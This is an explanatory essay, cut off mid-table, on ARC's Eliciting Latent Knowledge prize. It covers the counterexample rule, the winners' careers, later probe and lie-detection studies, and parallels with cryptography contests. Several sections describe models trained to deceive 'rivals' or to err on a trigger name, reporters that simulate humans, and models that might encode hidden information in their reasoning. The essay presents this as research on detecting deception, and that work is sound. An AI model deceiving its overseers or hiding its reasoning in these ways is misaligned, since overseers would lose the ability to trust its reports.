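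The top prize of $50,000 was the main incentive to be more original. Ajeya Cotra, who coauthored the ELK report but didn't work at ARC, estimated that 20 hours of work, starting from the finished report, would have given her about a 50% chance of winning $5,000. That is an expected $125 an hour, before counting the chance of a larger prize. For another 20 hours to pay as well, they would need about a 6% chance of turning a $5,000 entry into a $50,000 one. Nobody won $50,000, so an entrant who cared only about money may have done best to stop after getting past the list.

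The Alignment Research Center (ARC) paid for entries, so it could overlook people whose earlier remarks had made an entry possible. David Dalrymple, who won a retroactive prize, tried to correct this. In a comment on ARC's first-round results, he estimated that he would have been half as likely to have his idea if he hadn't read an earlier comment by Scott Viteri. He divided the credit using the Shapley value, which averages what each person adds over every order in which they could join. Viteri adds nothing on his own if he joins first, and raises the chance of the idea from 50% to 100% if he joins second. His average is therefore 25%, or $1,250 of Dalrymple's $5,000, and Dalrymple believed that ARC had paid Viteri this share.

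### Is a more complicated entry better?

If a listed counterexample breaks an idea, its author can keep adding parts until the counterexample no longer works. According to the Alignment Research Center, such additions helped most of the entries that limited which activations a reporter could read.

One could say such additions only delay the break. Under the worst-case standard, a strategy that fails in one possible situation is no more a solution than one that fails in a thousand. The builder can keep adding parts as the breaker keeps adding assumptions, which makes the proposal longer and harder to check without making it work.

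But each assumption the breaker has to add means the strategy fails in fewer situations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that some future system has a 50% chance of having all the listed features, and that the breaker's extra assumption holds in 40% of those cases. The part added to the strategy then reduces the chance of failure from 50% to 20%. This reduction didn't count under ARC's definition of a solution, but it would matter a great deal to a developer who had to choose some strategy.

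Some additions to the entries were clearly more useful than others. One proposal was to give reporters random selections of the predictor's activations, and ARC considered more elaborate ways of choosing them. It thought these might work somewhat better but would fail to the same counterexamples, so adding them wouldn't have helped an entrant win. By contrast, fixing in advance which activations a reporter could read forced ARC to assume that the predictor stored information unpredictably. That assumption was also a problem for Abram Demski's very different proposal about interventions. This addition looks like progress, because people could learn something about other strategies from ARC's reply. Under the rule, though, an entry could also win by forcing ARC to make an assumption that mattered to no other proposal.

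The rule could also undervalue a simple idea that was useful in practice but failed on a listed counterexample. ARC said that many interesting submissions hadn't met its condition for a prize, and that failing to win wasn't a consistent sign of a proposal's value.

### What entrants learned

Holden Karnofsky, the ARC board member who couldn't receive a prize, described his work on the contest in unusual detail. He had almost no formal technical education and had never read a machine learning textbook. He spent his first 10 to 15 hours reading the report, thinking about counterexamples, and getting ARC's feedback on rough ideas. He didn't think he was clearly on track for a prize at that point, but he spent about the same amount of time again and produced proposals for which ARC would have paid him $15,000.

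That would have been $500 to $750 an hour. Karnofsky wasn't excited about his proposals as substantive progress on alignment, but he thought he had achieved his own goal of understanding the report "well enough to nitpick it." The prize would have been a lot to pay if ARC had wanted only progress on ELK, but the contest did work as a way of getting someone to understand the problem.

But Karnofsky had advantages most beginners didn't. He had spent a lot of time discussing AI with Christiano, and he had reviewed a draft of the ELK report, which its authors clarified in response to his questions. When he encouraged other people to enter, he said the contest was less overwhelming than an open research problem because it asked for a single move and supplied several examples. He did the work knowing he couldn't be paid, so the clear task seems to have mattered more to him than the money.

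An ARC researcher said that the time someone took to produce a decent proposal could help to identify promising researchers. Someone with a technical degree but no experience of alignment might be a good fit for the field if they needed about 30 hours, with 10 spent on the report, 10 on resolving confusions and 10 on the proposal. Someone who already knew a lot about alignment might be a good researcher if they needed only two to eight hours, and many existing researchers would probably need less than an hour. The researcher added that a person who couldn't do this might still be good at alignment research. To use this measure, ARC would need to know how long an entry had taken as well as whether it won.

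The low bar may have encouraged people who would not otherwise have entered. One winner of an earlier contest, the AI Alignment Prize, suspected that some people had given up because the winning entries looked too polished to compete with. Despite the low bar for ELK, a machine learning engineer with seven years of experience thought of two strategies within two hours but hesitated to submit them for fear of wasting ARC's time. ARC replied that it would like to see them.

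The entrant who later asked whether their work was "Not Even Wrong" submitted an analysis but won nothing. The analysis reduced the problem to two facts: whether a diamond was visible and whether it was fake. People can see only the first, so they have to give a real diamond and a convincing fake the same label. The entrant concluded that nobody could train the AI to tell the two apart without giving it some information about the hidden fact.

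This is true of the simplified problem, but the ELK report starts from roughly the same point. A reader pointed out that the simplification had removed something a builder might use to make progress. In the original problem, the hidden fact is a complicated series of events, and an AI might learn to report on complicated events from simple ones that people understand. If the only hidden fact is a single true-or-false value, there is nothing to extrapolate from. The entrant answered that the aim had been to show that ARC would have to relax some of its assumptions. That might have been a valuable result for the full problem, but the analysis didn't establish it there. It also didn't offer a training strategy that withstood the listed counterexamples.

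The entrant was still glad to have tried the problem, but said the answer to their question might affect whether they wanted to contribute to AI safety. Another person, commenting on the first-round results, had spent a lot of time on what seemed to be dead ends but had learned some basics of modern machine learning.

A participant who later reviewed the ELK report said they got most of its value from seeing the builder-breaker method in use. They described weekend retreats about ELK and constant discussion of it among newcomers to AI safety in Berkeley. They guessed that at least 100 people had worked on the problem, and quite plausibly more than 500. They also accepted that this attention might have reduced independent thinking. Many people remained confused about basics, such as whether a solution to ELK would solve the whole alignment problem.

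### What the winners did next

Several winners went on to work in alignment, but some of them had been heading there already.

Sam Marks, who won the largest first-round prize, was then studying for a doctorate in pure mathematics at Harvard. Marks's home page, *Samuel Marks*, dates the doctorate to May 2023. Marks joined the summer 2022 cohort of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, according to its profile *Sam Marks*. ARC was among the organisations that supplied mentors that year. Marks now leads a team at Anthropic. According to another MATS profile, *Samuel Marks*, one of the problems the team works on is detecting when language models are lying, even when this is hard to tell from their inputs and outputs. This problem is close to ELK. The prize may have helped Marks change fields, but Marks must already have had some interest in alignment to enter the contest while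 studying number theory.

Jacob Hilton, who won two first-round awards (one shared), joined the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and is one of the five people on its *Full-time researchers* page. He was already in the field before the prize. MATS's *Jacob Hilton* describes his earlier work at OpenAI on training models from human feedback and on interpretability, the study of what happens inside models. He also published an essay on truthful language models on 17 January 2022, while the contest was still open. His entries may have helped ARC decide to hire him, but ARC could have found him without them.

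In January 2022, Viteri switched his doctoral research at Stanford from formal verification, which uses mathematics to check that programs are correct, to AI alignment. He explains in his CV that he switched because he believed alignment was the most morally significant project he could work on. Before ARC announced the contest, he had already written the comment that helped Dalrymple, so his interest in ELK came before the prize.

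Adam Jermyn, who won with Nicholas Schiefer, had been an astrophysicist. The Simons Foundation's *Adam Jermyn* says that he held a research fellowship from 2019 to 2022 and then became an independent researcher in AI interpretability and safety. The contest may have helped him switch fields, but the timing fits just as well if he entered because he was already planning to leave astrophysics.

The participant who reviewed the report gives a more direct example. They invited a friend, Tamera Lanham, to Berkeley to work on ELK with them, and she ended up moving there to train in AI safety. Forethought's *Tamera Lanham* records that she later worked on Anthropic's alignment team before joining Forethought as a visiting scholar. The reviewer thought ELK had probably sped up her career considerably, but didn't know when she would otherwise have had the chance to come. Her story also doesn't separate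 the effect of the prize from that of the report or the invitation.

The 24 honorable mentions could serve as a rough comparison group for the winners. If people who narrowly missed a prize entered alignment about as often as people who narrowly won one, the prize itself probably made little difference to their careers. But ARC didn't name the honorable mentions in its results, and the comparison wouldn't show how the contest affected participants as a whole.

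### What happened to the entries

At least one winning entry led to substantial further work by someone else. A researcher in a later MATS programme wrote a long explanation of Demski's proposal, which gives another reason why interventions might catch a human simulator. The questioner chose the change to the predictor's state, so they know the diamond is gone even if the footage still shows it. The reporter has no record of the change. If it answers as an ordinary viewer would, the questioner can tell it is wrong.

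The researcher found another way the proposal could fail. The reporter is supposed to make the smallest possible change to the predictor, but nobody can be sure that it has. It might make a larger change that people could see on camera, so that a human simulator would give the right answers.

Viteri's entry was about translating between how two intelligences see the world, and he kept working on such translations and gave talks about them. His later experiments are closer to the entries that trained a reporter to be useful to another AI. In *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to write out its reasoning and then answer using only that text, without seeing the question again. Its accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 19.6% to 57.1%, compared with 63.3% for a version that could still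 see the question.

A model trained like this could hide information in its text, as a bad reporter could in its answers. To discourage this, Viteri and colleagues penalised text that the original model would have been unlikely to write. They then gave the text to other models, including the much weaker GPT-2, and found that the text helped them too. This is good evidence that the model hadn't invented a private code. But these questions had known answers, and the experiment doesn't show what a much more capable model would do when nobody could check its answers.

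Marks also coauthored a paper on a related problem, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained models to use particular pieces of knowledge without openly stating them, then studied how to discover what the models knew. Because the researchers chose the secrets, they could check a method's findings against known answers, which ELK lacks.

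Reactions to the original entries were mostly lukewarm. The following year, a moderator of LessWrong, a forum where researchers discuss AI alignment, wrote that they knew of no new proposal that people had judged incredibly promising. This was one person's impression, but the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger called Demski's ELK work some of the most exciting on the problem at the time.

After the results, ARC's Mark Xu said that about nine months of work had mostly ruled out a simple trick for solving ELK. He still thought progress was rapid and put the chance of a full worst-case solution at perhaps one in three. The problem remained open in June 2026, when Friedl published the impossibility theorem.

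## What can a counterexample test not show?

A counterexample test can't show that an unbroken proposal is sound, or that one broken immediately would fail on any system people actually build. The contest also couldn't show how often unsound proposals survive or workable ones are broken, because nobody knew which strategies were sound.

### When nobody finds a counterexample

If ARC had paid for any proposal that its judges couldn't break, the value of surviving would have depended on how likely an entry was to be sound in the first place and on how good the judges were at finding flaws. Let *p* be the prior chance that an entry is sound, and *d* the chance that the judges find a flaw that exists. If judges never break a sound entry, Bayes' rule gives

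P(sound | unbroken) = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*))

Suppose 10 of 1,000 entries are sound, so *p* is 1%. Judges who find 90% of flaws break 891 of the 990 unsound entries and miss 99. That leaves 109 unbroken entries, of which 10, or about 9%, are sound.

| Chance that judges find a flaw | Unsound entries they miss, out of 990 | Chance that an unbroken entry is sound |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 495 | 2% |
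| 90% | 99 | 9% |
| 99% | about 10 | 50% |
| 99.9% | about 1 | 91% |

If about one entry in a hundred is sound, judges could miss only about one flawed entry in a hundred for an entry with no known counterexample to be as likely sound as not. More judges help if they miss different flaws. Two independent judges who each find half the flaws would together find 75%, which raises the chance that such an entry is sound from 2% with one judge to about 4%. Judges who learned from the same report how to look for counterexamples would probably miss many of the same flaws.

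The prior chance that an entry is sound matters just as much. For ELK it could be zero, because a worst-case solution may not exist. In that case, every entry without a known counterexample is still unsound, however good the judges are.

Philosophers of science have long disagreed about what a theory gains by surviving tests. Karl Popper held that a theory is corroborated when it survives serious attempts to refute it, but denied that this makes it probable. Deborah Mayo asks how severe the test was. On her view, passing is good evidence only if the test would very probably have exposed a flaw had there been one. In the formula, severity is roughly *d*. (Mayo distrusts prior probabilities, so she wouldn't use the formula herself.)

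Passing a fixed list of counterexamples is even weaker evidence. Judges who are free to think of new counterexamples have some chance of finding any flaw, but a fixed list can expose only the flaws its counterexamples cover. Entrants also saw ARC's list in advance and could revise their strategies until they passed. Suppose the list would catch 90% of unsound first drafts but only 20% of unsound revised entries. A passing entry then has about a 1.2% chance of being sound, only slightly more than the 1% chance it had before the test.

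### When somebody finds one

A valid counterexample proves that a strategy fails in some possible situation, but not that the situation will ever come up. The participant who reviewed the ELK report found ARC's focus on such situations strange and thought it more natural to rank proposals by how much each would reduce the chance of misalignment. The reviewer wanted ARC to discuss problems of medium difficulty and to explain what it would do if it expected human-level AI within two years and still had no worst-case solution.

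A counterexample test does not show how likely a strategy is to fail. If one strategy fails for a kind of predictor that has a 5% chance of existing and another fails for a kind that has a 60% chance, a breaker can defeat both, but a developer should prefer the first.

The 5% and the 60% are hard to estimate because they depend on what large networks tend to learn, and wide disagreement about this was part of why ARC adopted the worst-case standard. Ranking strategies one at a time can also hide the chance that they all fail together. Christiano (2026), in *Returning to ARC*, gives existing methods of alignment and control a 20–30% chance of breaking down before AI is broadly superhuman, and worries that many of them depend on the same hopes about how models generalise. Three strategies that each have a 20% chance of failing would all fail less than 1% of the time if their failures were independent,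 but 20% of the time if they shared a single cause. A backup that doesn't rely on the shared hopes could therefore be worth having even if it ranked last on its own.

In 2022 Mark Xu, commenting on results from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), said ARC probably wouldn't relax the worst-case standard until it found a counterexample that seemed like a fundamental reason why no solution was possible. The researchers had core intuitions about why ELK ought to be solvable, and expected to continue until those proved wrong or they had gone a long time without progress. Xu put the chance of finding a full worst-case solution at about one in three.

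One critic replied that requiring a strategy to work for all models is a mistake that "locks out the most promising directions for solving" ELK. Like ARC's argument, the critic's starts from the fact that more than one reporter fits the training data, so something other than the data has to favour the honest one. It could be some structure that real models have, but no such structure is present in every model a breaker can imagine, so a strategy that has to work for all of them can't use it.

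*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) suggests that a model may represent a real diamond and a faked picture of one in noticeably different ways. A single yes-or-no sensor wouldn't reveal the difference, but a video might, because its many details normally fit together. The researchers call this view quite speculative and aren't confident that it holds in every case. In the builder-breaker game, the breaker would describe a case where it doesn't.

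ARC's rules let entrants argue that a listed situation was impossible, but most of what people know about neural networks comes from experiments, which can support "usually" much more easily than "always". So the objection is right that, in practice, the standard excluded many assumptions that might be true of real systems. Whether ARC should have accepted them depends on whether one wants a strategy to use soon or a theory that doesn't rely on experimental results.

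### How ARC's own research changed

By late 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) was working on a different way to catch tampering. Its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* uses the same example of the diamond, the cameras and the predictor. Instead of training a reporter, ARC would look for an explanation of why the predictor forecasts a diamond on camera in ordinary episodes. It would then check whether the same explanation accounts for the forecast for each new plan. If the predictor forecasts a diamond for some other reason, people should be suspicious.

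This avoids the translation problem, since nobody has to match the predictor's concepts to human ones. Filan (2023), introducing an interview with Xu, says the hope is to detect bad behaviour without knowing exactly what it looks like.

ARC then looked for counterexamples to its own idea. Two mechanisms might produce the same output with no efficient way to tell them apart. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* illustrates this possibility with probabilistic tests for prime numbers. A prime always passes the simplest of these, Fermat's test. But 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17, also passes unless the tester happens to pick a number that shares a factor with it. Someone who sees only a series of passes can't tell whether the number is prime.

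ARC accepted that an example like this might interest only theorists. It would not show how often real systems fail, or how to design algorithms that still work fairly well when they do. But ARC was looking for worst-case solutions, so it considered even exotic counterexamples extremely valuable. This is a reasonable answer to the participant's complaint, but it defends counterexamples only as a tool for worst-case research, not as a way to choose what to deploy.

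The Alignment Research Center (ARC) also needed a definition of an explanation. It turned to heuristic arguments, which estimate a quantity by presuming that things are unrelated until someone points out a connection. ARC described formalising this presumption as central to its approach to ELK.

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) made the goal more concrete. It describes an attempt to estimate a network's average behaviour better than by running it on random inputs. Suppose a detector reports a catastrophe only if three conditions all hold, each with a chance of one in a million. If the network's structure shows that the conditions are independent, the chance of a report is one in 10¹⁸. Estimating that chance directly would take about 10¹⁸ random trials, but estimating the three conditions separately takes about three million.

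ARC calls its general conjecture the matching sampling principle. It holds that for any network, with any weights, some explanation of roughly the same length as the weights would let an algorithm estimate the network's average output as well as sampling does. The algorithm gets as much time as it takes to run the network on 1/ε² inputs, and has to satisfy

(estimate − true average)² ≤ ε² × variance of the output

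If ε is 0.1, it gets the time for 100 runs, and its squared error can be at most a hundredth of the variance. Averaging 100 random runs would do about equally well. (The full version asks many questions about the same network and averages the error over them, because otherwise the explanation could just contain the answer.)

The algorithm also has to be mechanistic. ARC has no formal definition of this, but roughly it means that the algorithm works from the network's structure and never assumes that unchecked inputs resemble checked ones. Suppose a network takes 20-bit inputs, there is a simple argument that its average output is 0, and the network outputs 1 on each of the 100 inputs the algorithm tries. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimate would be 100/2²⁰, or about 0.0001, unless the algorithm also had an explanation of why the other inputs should give 1. ARC is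 as cautious about a network that has behaved well so far as a breaker is about a strategy with no known counterexample.

### Does the worst-case aim still stand?

The principle covers every possible setting of the weights, including the most difficult ones. In a version meant to be more useful, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) averages over the randomness in training and lets a second algorithm build the explanation while tracking the network's training. The contest had also allowed a small chance of failure from randomness in training, so this change is less of a retreat than it may seem. ARC also expects its algorithms to do substantially better on trained networks than the worst-case bounds it can prove.

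In June 2026, Mike Winer of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) gave a personal account of its plan in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*. Winer describes one part as an attempt to turn worst-case problems into average-case ones by treating a very unusual set of weights as a typical product of some particular process. Watching training matters because somebody could obfuscate a finished network so thoroughly that analysing it would be hopeless. ARC had used obfuscation to break contest entries, and its own plan now had to get around the same problem.

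Winer applies the strict standard only to the model. Training has optimised the model's weights to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, but nothing has optimised the rest of the world to do so. ARC is therefore willing to learn about the world from samples, such as how often people ask a chatbot for help with homework. This assumes that only the model might be deceptive, which is close to what the objector wanted in 2022.

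ARC still cares about the worst case, according to other descriptions of its work. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, ARC's Jacob Hilton explains that if you can do a billion runs, the interesting failures are those with less than a one-in-a-billion chance, since these may become much more common when the inputs change. Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations*, an outside survey, also lists ARC's target as the worst case.

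Mechanistic anomaly detection has done less well. Winer says it is "mostly on the back burner" and can't explain how it would work. Nobody has yet stated the hope behind it as a precise mathematical conjecture.

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left very sceptical of the whole agenda. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), he argues that some facts have no deeper explanation. For example, a language model has to learn that "Obama" often follows "Barack", and there is little more to say about it. But if ARC accepts this as a brute fact, it needs a reason not to accept "the model always behaves nicely when we ask it to" in the same way. Otherwise, a deceptive model could go undetected.

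A researcher who had returned to ARC replied in 2026 that ARC no longer left any facts about pure computation unexplained. Its methods should work out from a chess model's internals how much less likely the model is to win after losing its queen, and do so more accurately than playing many games would. ARC would accept unexplained facts only where data came from the outside world, and would prefer the simplest ones. "The model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model itself, so it wouldn't qualify. The researcher also said the agenda didn't promise that all future AI systems would be aligned.

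Christiano, now ARC's executive director, describes the plan as two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, and he thinks this is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the phenomenon, and he gives this less than a 50% chance. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its work obsolete, and says ARC can't yet explain even the simplest networks to its own standard. But he expects the methods, if they work, to keep working even if competitive training always produces models that try to game it, which is the part of the worst-case aim that matters most to him.

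The 10% isn't comparable with Xu's one in three, because their goals differ and the 10% has a deadline. A single counterexample could refute the first bet in principle, but it would be hard to recognise, since failing to find an explanation doesn't prove that none exists. The second bet is easier to test. Christiano thinks that if ARC is going to fail, there is a significant chance it will find out within 6 to 12 months.

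### An early attempt on real models

While ARC worked on theory, other researchers looked for latent knowledge in real language models. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced an early method called contrast-consistent search. It uses no labels to train a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations and so does the job of ARC's reporter.

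The method takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and gives the model two versions, one ending in "Yes" and one in "No". The probe turns the activations for each version into a probability that it is true, *p*₊ and *p*₋. Training then minimises

[*p*₊ − (1 − *p*₋)]² + min(*p*₊, *p*₋)²

The first term of the loss is small if the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to one, as they should. The second discourages the probe from assigning 50% to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

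Farquhar, Vikrant Varma (who had won an ELK prize) and colleagues found a flaw in this method. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), they proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can achieve a perfect loss. For example, a probe could give *p*₊ = 1 and *p*₋ = 0 for every question with an even number of letters, and the reverse for the rest. Its answers would be perfectly consistent but unrelated to the truth.

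The theorem doesn't show that training would find such a probe, so the paper also reports experiments. These used film reviews that the method could sort into positive and negative, with the word "Banana" or "Shed" added at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, no better than guessing, and many of the probes had learned to tell "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes learned to predict Alice's opinion instead of the review's. In another version, Alice classified most texts correctly but always gave wrong answers about companies, because she disliked capitalism. The probes differed from each other only in their random starting values, but almost half of them gave Alice's answer about companies.

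This looks very much like the human simulator. Farquhar and colleagues expected better methods to have the same problem, since a capable model will represent the beliefs of many people. They also gave a simpler explanation for the experiment in which the prompt states Alice's opinion. The probe might only be detecting whether the prompt contains "positive" or "negative" twice, or one of each.

But this failure had a different cause from those in ARC's counterexamples. ARC worried that a bad reporter would be simpler or faster than an honest one. Here the probe learned whichever feature was most prominent in the activations. An ordinary classifier trained with correct labels worked well in all the experiments.

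### What researchers found in 2025 and 2026

Later methods still depend on how prominent a concept is in the model. Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had a model label a dataset so that its labels were consistent and helped predict each other. They also made up a task in which the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. Nothing made this rule prominent in the model, and the method did no better than guessing.

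Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested a wider range of methods. Some used no labels, and others trained on easy labelled examples in the hope of generalising to harder ones. In one experiment, each school mathematics problem came with a right and a wrong solution, and the researchers altered one of the two at random.

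| Change to one of the two solutions | Effect on the accuracy of most methods |
|---|---|
| A character agrees with it | Falls by more than 10 percentage points |
| Extra punctuation | Changes by less than 5 points |
| Past or future tense | Changes by less than 2 points |

They also asked whether political statements were factually accurate. Nearly all the methods gave answers that matched the statements' political leaning better than their truth. Combining many probes, in the hope that one tracked the truth, helped in some cases but not reliably. ARC had doubted the similar idea of training many reporters and keeping those that agreed.

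The researchers could easily see all these failures because they had the answers. In real use, nobody would have the answers, and Canavan and colleagues warn that a method could fail unnoticed until something went badly wrong.

Some of the results are better news for strategies that ARC had broken. Canavan and colleagues tried something like the baseline from the builder-breaker game when they trained a probe on labelled easy statements and used it to pick out malicious computer commands. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With a large Llama model the probe scored 0.87. When at least 99% of their training examples were safe, none of the other methods scored above 0.75. (With a smaller model, the easy-to-hard probe managed only 0.67.)

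In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Simple probes could usually still extract the right answer from the models' activations. The best method recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than those it was trained on. A form of mechanistic anomaly detection flagged the untruthful behaviour with an AUROC of 0.95. A breaker could describe a counterexample to these methods in one sentence, but they worked quite well on the models tested.

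*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) revives the idea of extrapolating to better evaluators. The researchers train a model on a range of oversight qualities and then ask it to answer as if an ideal evaluator were checking. ARC's counterexample to this idea was that a model might treat an evaluator it had never seen as a sign that something had gone wrong. People can now test whether real models do this.

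*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) contains the closest experimental match to ARC's two reporters. A prompt gives a model a secret bit, either 0 or 1, and the model earns a reward for telling the truth to an ally and giving the opposite answer to a rival. With allies, the true bit and the rewarded answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations could fit the labels by learning either one. With rivals, the two are opposites, so a probe that has learned the true bit should score near 1, and one that has learned the rewarded answer should score near 0.

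| Model | How it answers rivals | AUROC of a probe trained on allies only | AUROC of a probe trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, three training runs | Always falsely | 0.006 on average | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, larger training steps and batches | Always falsely | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, original settings | Same answer whatever the bit | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B | Same answer whatever the bit | 0.969 | 1.000 |

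In the top two rows, the probe behaves like a reporter that has learned the wrong thing, even though the truth can still be found in the activations. In the other two rows, it mostly tracks the truth. These results fit Christiano and colleagues' view that it wasn't obvious which reporter the baseline strategy would produce.

However, the repair wouldn't solve ELK. Training a probe on both kinds of conversation requires truthful labels for cases in which the model deceives people, and in ELK nobody has those labels. The game is also very simple. The prompt states the bit, so the probe may just be reading a stored copy of it. When models had to infer the bit instead, none of them deceived rivals reliably.

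The most basic of ARC's counterexamples has turned up in real models. Some probes fit every label but still track what somebody thinks, or what somebody expects to hear. The more exotic counterexamples have no such support, because none of these experiments involved a model whose concepts were too alien for people to recognise, an obfuscated reporter, or tampering that no person could detect. The researchers could measure the results only because they knew all the answers.

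In September 2026, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues used data to do something similar to what ARC's breaker does. For *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, they collected 8,916 responses from three language models, half with the models acting as ordinary assistants and half with them playing characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Many of the eight existing probes they tested failed to flag the characters' false statements. The researchers suspected that the probes were tracking something that usually accompanies truth, so they built three tests in which the two didn't occur together.

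In one test, the model was told to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", broke the formatting rule, while the false answer, "[11]", followed it. A probe that had learned to recognise whether an answer follows instructions, rather than whether it is true, would score the false answer higher. The other two tests checked in the same way whether a probe had learned to recognise statements to which the model assigned high probability, or statements that matched a character's private beliefs. Each of the eight probes failed at least one test.

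Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a new probe on elementary facts, including answers that conflicted with instructions, and it passed all three tests. This is progress on those three problems. But they designed the probe after learning how the others had failed, so its success is much the same kind of evidence as an ELK entry handling ARC's published list of counterexamples.

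## Would the same test work for other prizes?

A counterexample rule could work for some other prizes, but it depends on conditions that the ELK contest met and most alignment prizes haven't. Public cryptography competitions meet nearly all of these conditions, and they have a large advantage over ELK because people can run an attack on a computer instead of arguing about whether it would work.

### What the ELK contest depended on

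ARC's rule relied on six things:

1. The problem was narrow. The Alignment Research Center even advised entrants not to worry about predictors that had learned anything more complicated than inference in an unknown model of the world.
2. Entries were precise enough to attack.
3. Builders and breakers roughly agreed on what counted as a counterexample.
4. ARC published a starting list of counterexamples.
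5. Breaking a proposal usually took less work than writing one.
6. The judges could find the breaks themselves.

A contest could do without some of these conditions. Without a published list, judges can still break entries, but entrants can't tell in advance whether they will win. If the judges aren't good at breaking entries, the organisers can ask outsiders to do it. But people must agree on what counts as a break, because otherwise they can only discuss the entries and can't test them.

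The time it takes to break an entry matters more in a larger contest. If ARC had needed 20 hours to break each of its 197 entries, the work would have taken 3,940 hours, or about two years of full-time work for one person. Overlap among the entries also reduced the work, and entries in another contest might not overlap as much.

### Cryptography competitions

For decades, cryptographers have chosen public standards by something like the builder-breaker game. People submit schemes, everyone tries to break them, and a standards body chooses among the survivors. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran such a competition for post-quantum cryptography, meaning schemes that should stay secure against quantum computers. In 2017 it posted 69 complete submissions.

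Researchers began to break them almost at once. Bernstein and Lange (2020), in *Crypto horror stories*, count attacks on 8 of the 69 by the end of 2017, some of them within days. Bernstein (2023), in *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*, counts 20 broken during the first round, which ended in January 2019. That is 29%, close to an earlier estimate that a scheme has about a one-in-three chance of a public break within a year. (The estimate came from the 15 entries to the competition that produced AES, now the most widely used cipher of its kind.)

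NIST defined in advance what counted as a break. Submitters had to state which security property their scheme aimed for, and defeating that property had to take at least as much work as finding a 128-bit AES key by brute force, which NIST estimated at about 2¹⁴³ basic operations on an ordinary computer. Bernstein counts a scheme as broken if somebody has publicly shown that its smallest proposed version can be defeated with less work than that.

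Surviving the first round was little guarantee that a scheme was secure. Bernstein calls the failure rates "strikingly high" even for schemes that nobody broke in that round, and for those NIST advanced. Two of the best-known failures came in 2022, more than four years into the process.

Rainbow was a signature scheme from 2005 that relied on the difficulty of solving many quadratic equations at once. It was a finalist when Ward Beullens showed, in February 2022, that a laptop could recover a secret key for its smallest version in a weekend. SIKE was a scheme for agreeing on a secret key, based on maps between elliptic curves. Its central idea dated from 2011. NIST selected it for a fourth round in July 2022, and a few weeks later Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke its smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core.

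One of the main ingredients of their attack was a theorem that Ernst Kani had published 25 years earlier, in 1997. It came from a part of mathematics that few people attacking SIKE knew well. More years of scrutiny by the same community might not have helped much, since judges can all miss the same flaws. Bernstein points out that any process that skips publicly broken schemes will look perfect when it makes its selection.

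Unlike ARC, though, NIST was choosing standards that other people would rely on. Rainbow withstood the attacks known in 2017, so it would probably have earned a prize under a rule like ARC's. It would have been a mistake to make Rainbow a standard, but not to award it that prize.

The biggest difference from ELK is what a breaker has to produce. Anyone who doubted the attack on SIKE could run it and check whether it recovered the secret key. A counterexample to an ELK entry is an argument about a predictor that nobody has built, so ARC and P could only keep exchanging arguments.

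Even in cryptography, people can't always run the attack. The designers of the Kyber-512 scheme estimated that breaking it would take 2¹⁵¹ operations, but said the true figure could be up to 2¹⁶ times higher or lower. That range, from 2¹³⁵ to 2¹⁶⁷, includes NIST's threshold of 2¹⁴³. Nobody can check whether Kyber-512 meets the threshold by running the attack, because no computer could finish it.

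Bernstein counts unclear cases as unbroken, but notes that the real failure rate could be much higher. ARC did the opposite and let a plausible counterexample stand until the builder refuted it. Under Bernstein's convention, the obfuscated human simulator wouldn't have broken anything, because nobody had shown that a real one would need little enough computation. Either convention can be reasonable, but a contest has to choose one before it opens, because the choice decides many of the results.

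NIST also didn't have to find the attacks itself. Breaking a well-known scheme earns a cryptographer a reputation, so outsiders did much of the work without a prize. Another alignment contest could attract outside help by paying for counterexamples as well as proposals. The judges would then only have to check the counterexamples, although in a contest like ELK, checking them is a good part of the difficulty.

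### Alignment prizes with other rules

Most alignment prizes have relied on the opinion of a panel. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that studied the idea of a very large alignment prize in 2022, thought entrants needed a clearer target than "these five alignment researchers think your proposal will work", a point it credited to ARC's Mark Xu. It also noted that successful prizes had often been for engineering problems in which everyone could see when someone had won. ARC's rule falls between these two approaches, since a panel still decides but has to give a particular kind of reason.

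The AI Alignment Prize, which ran from 2017 to 2019, had no such rule. It was for publicly posted work that advanced people's understanding of alignment. Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano, in *Announcement*, reported over 40 entries to the first round and raised its prize money from a planned $5,000 to $15,000. LessWrong gives these figures for the four rounds:

| Round | Entries | Winners | Prize money |
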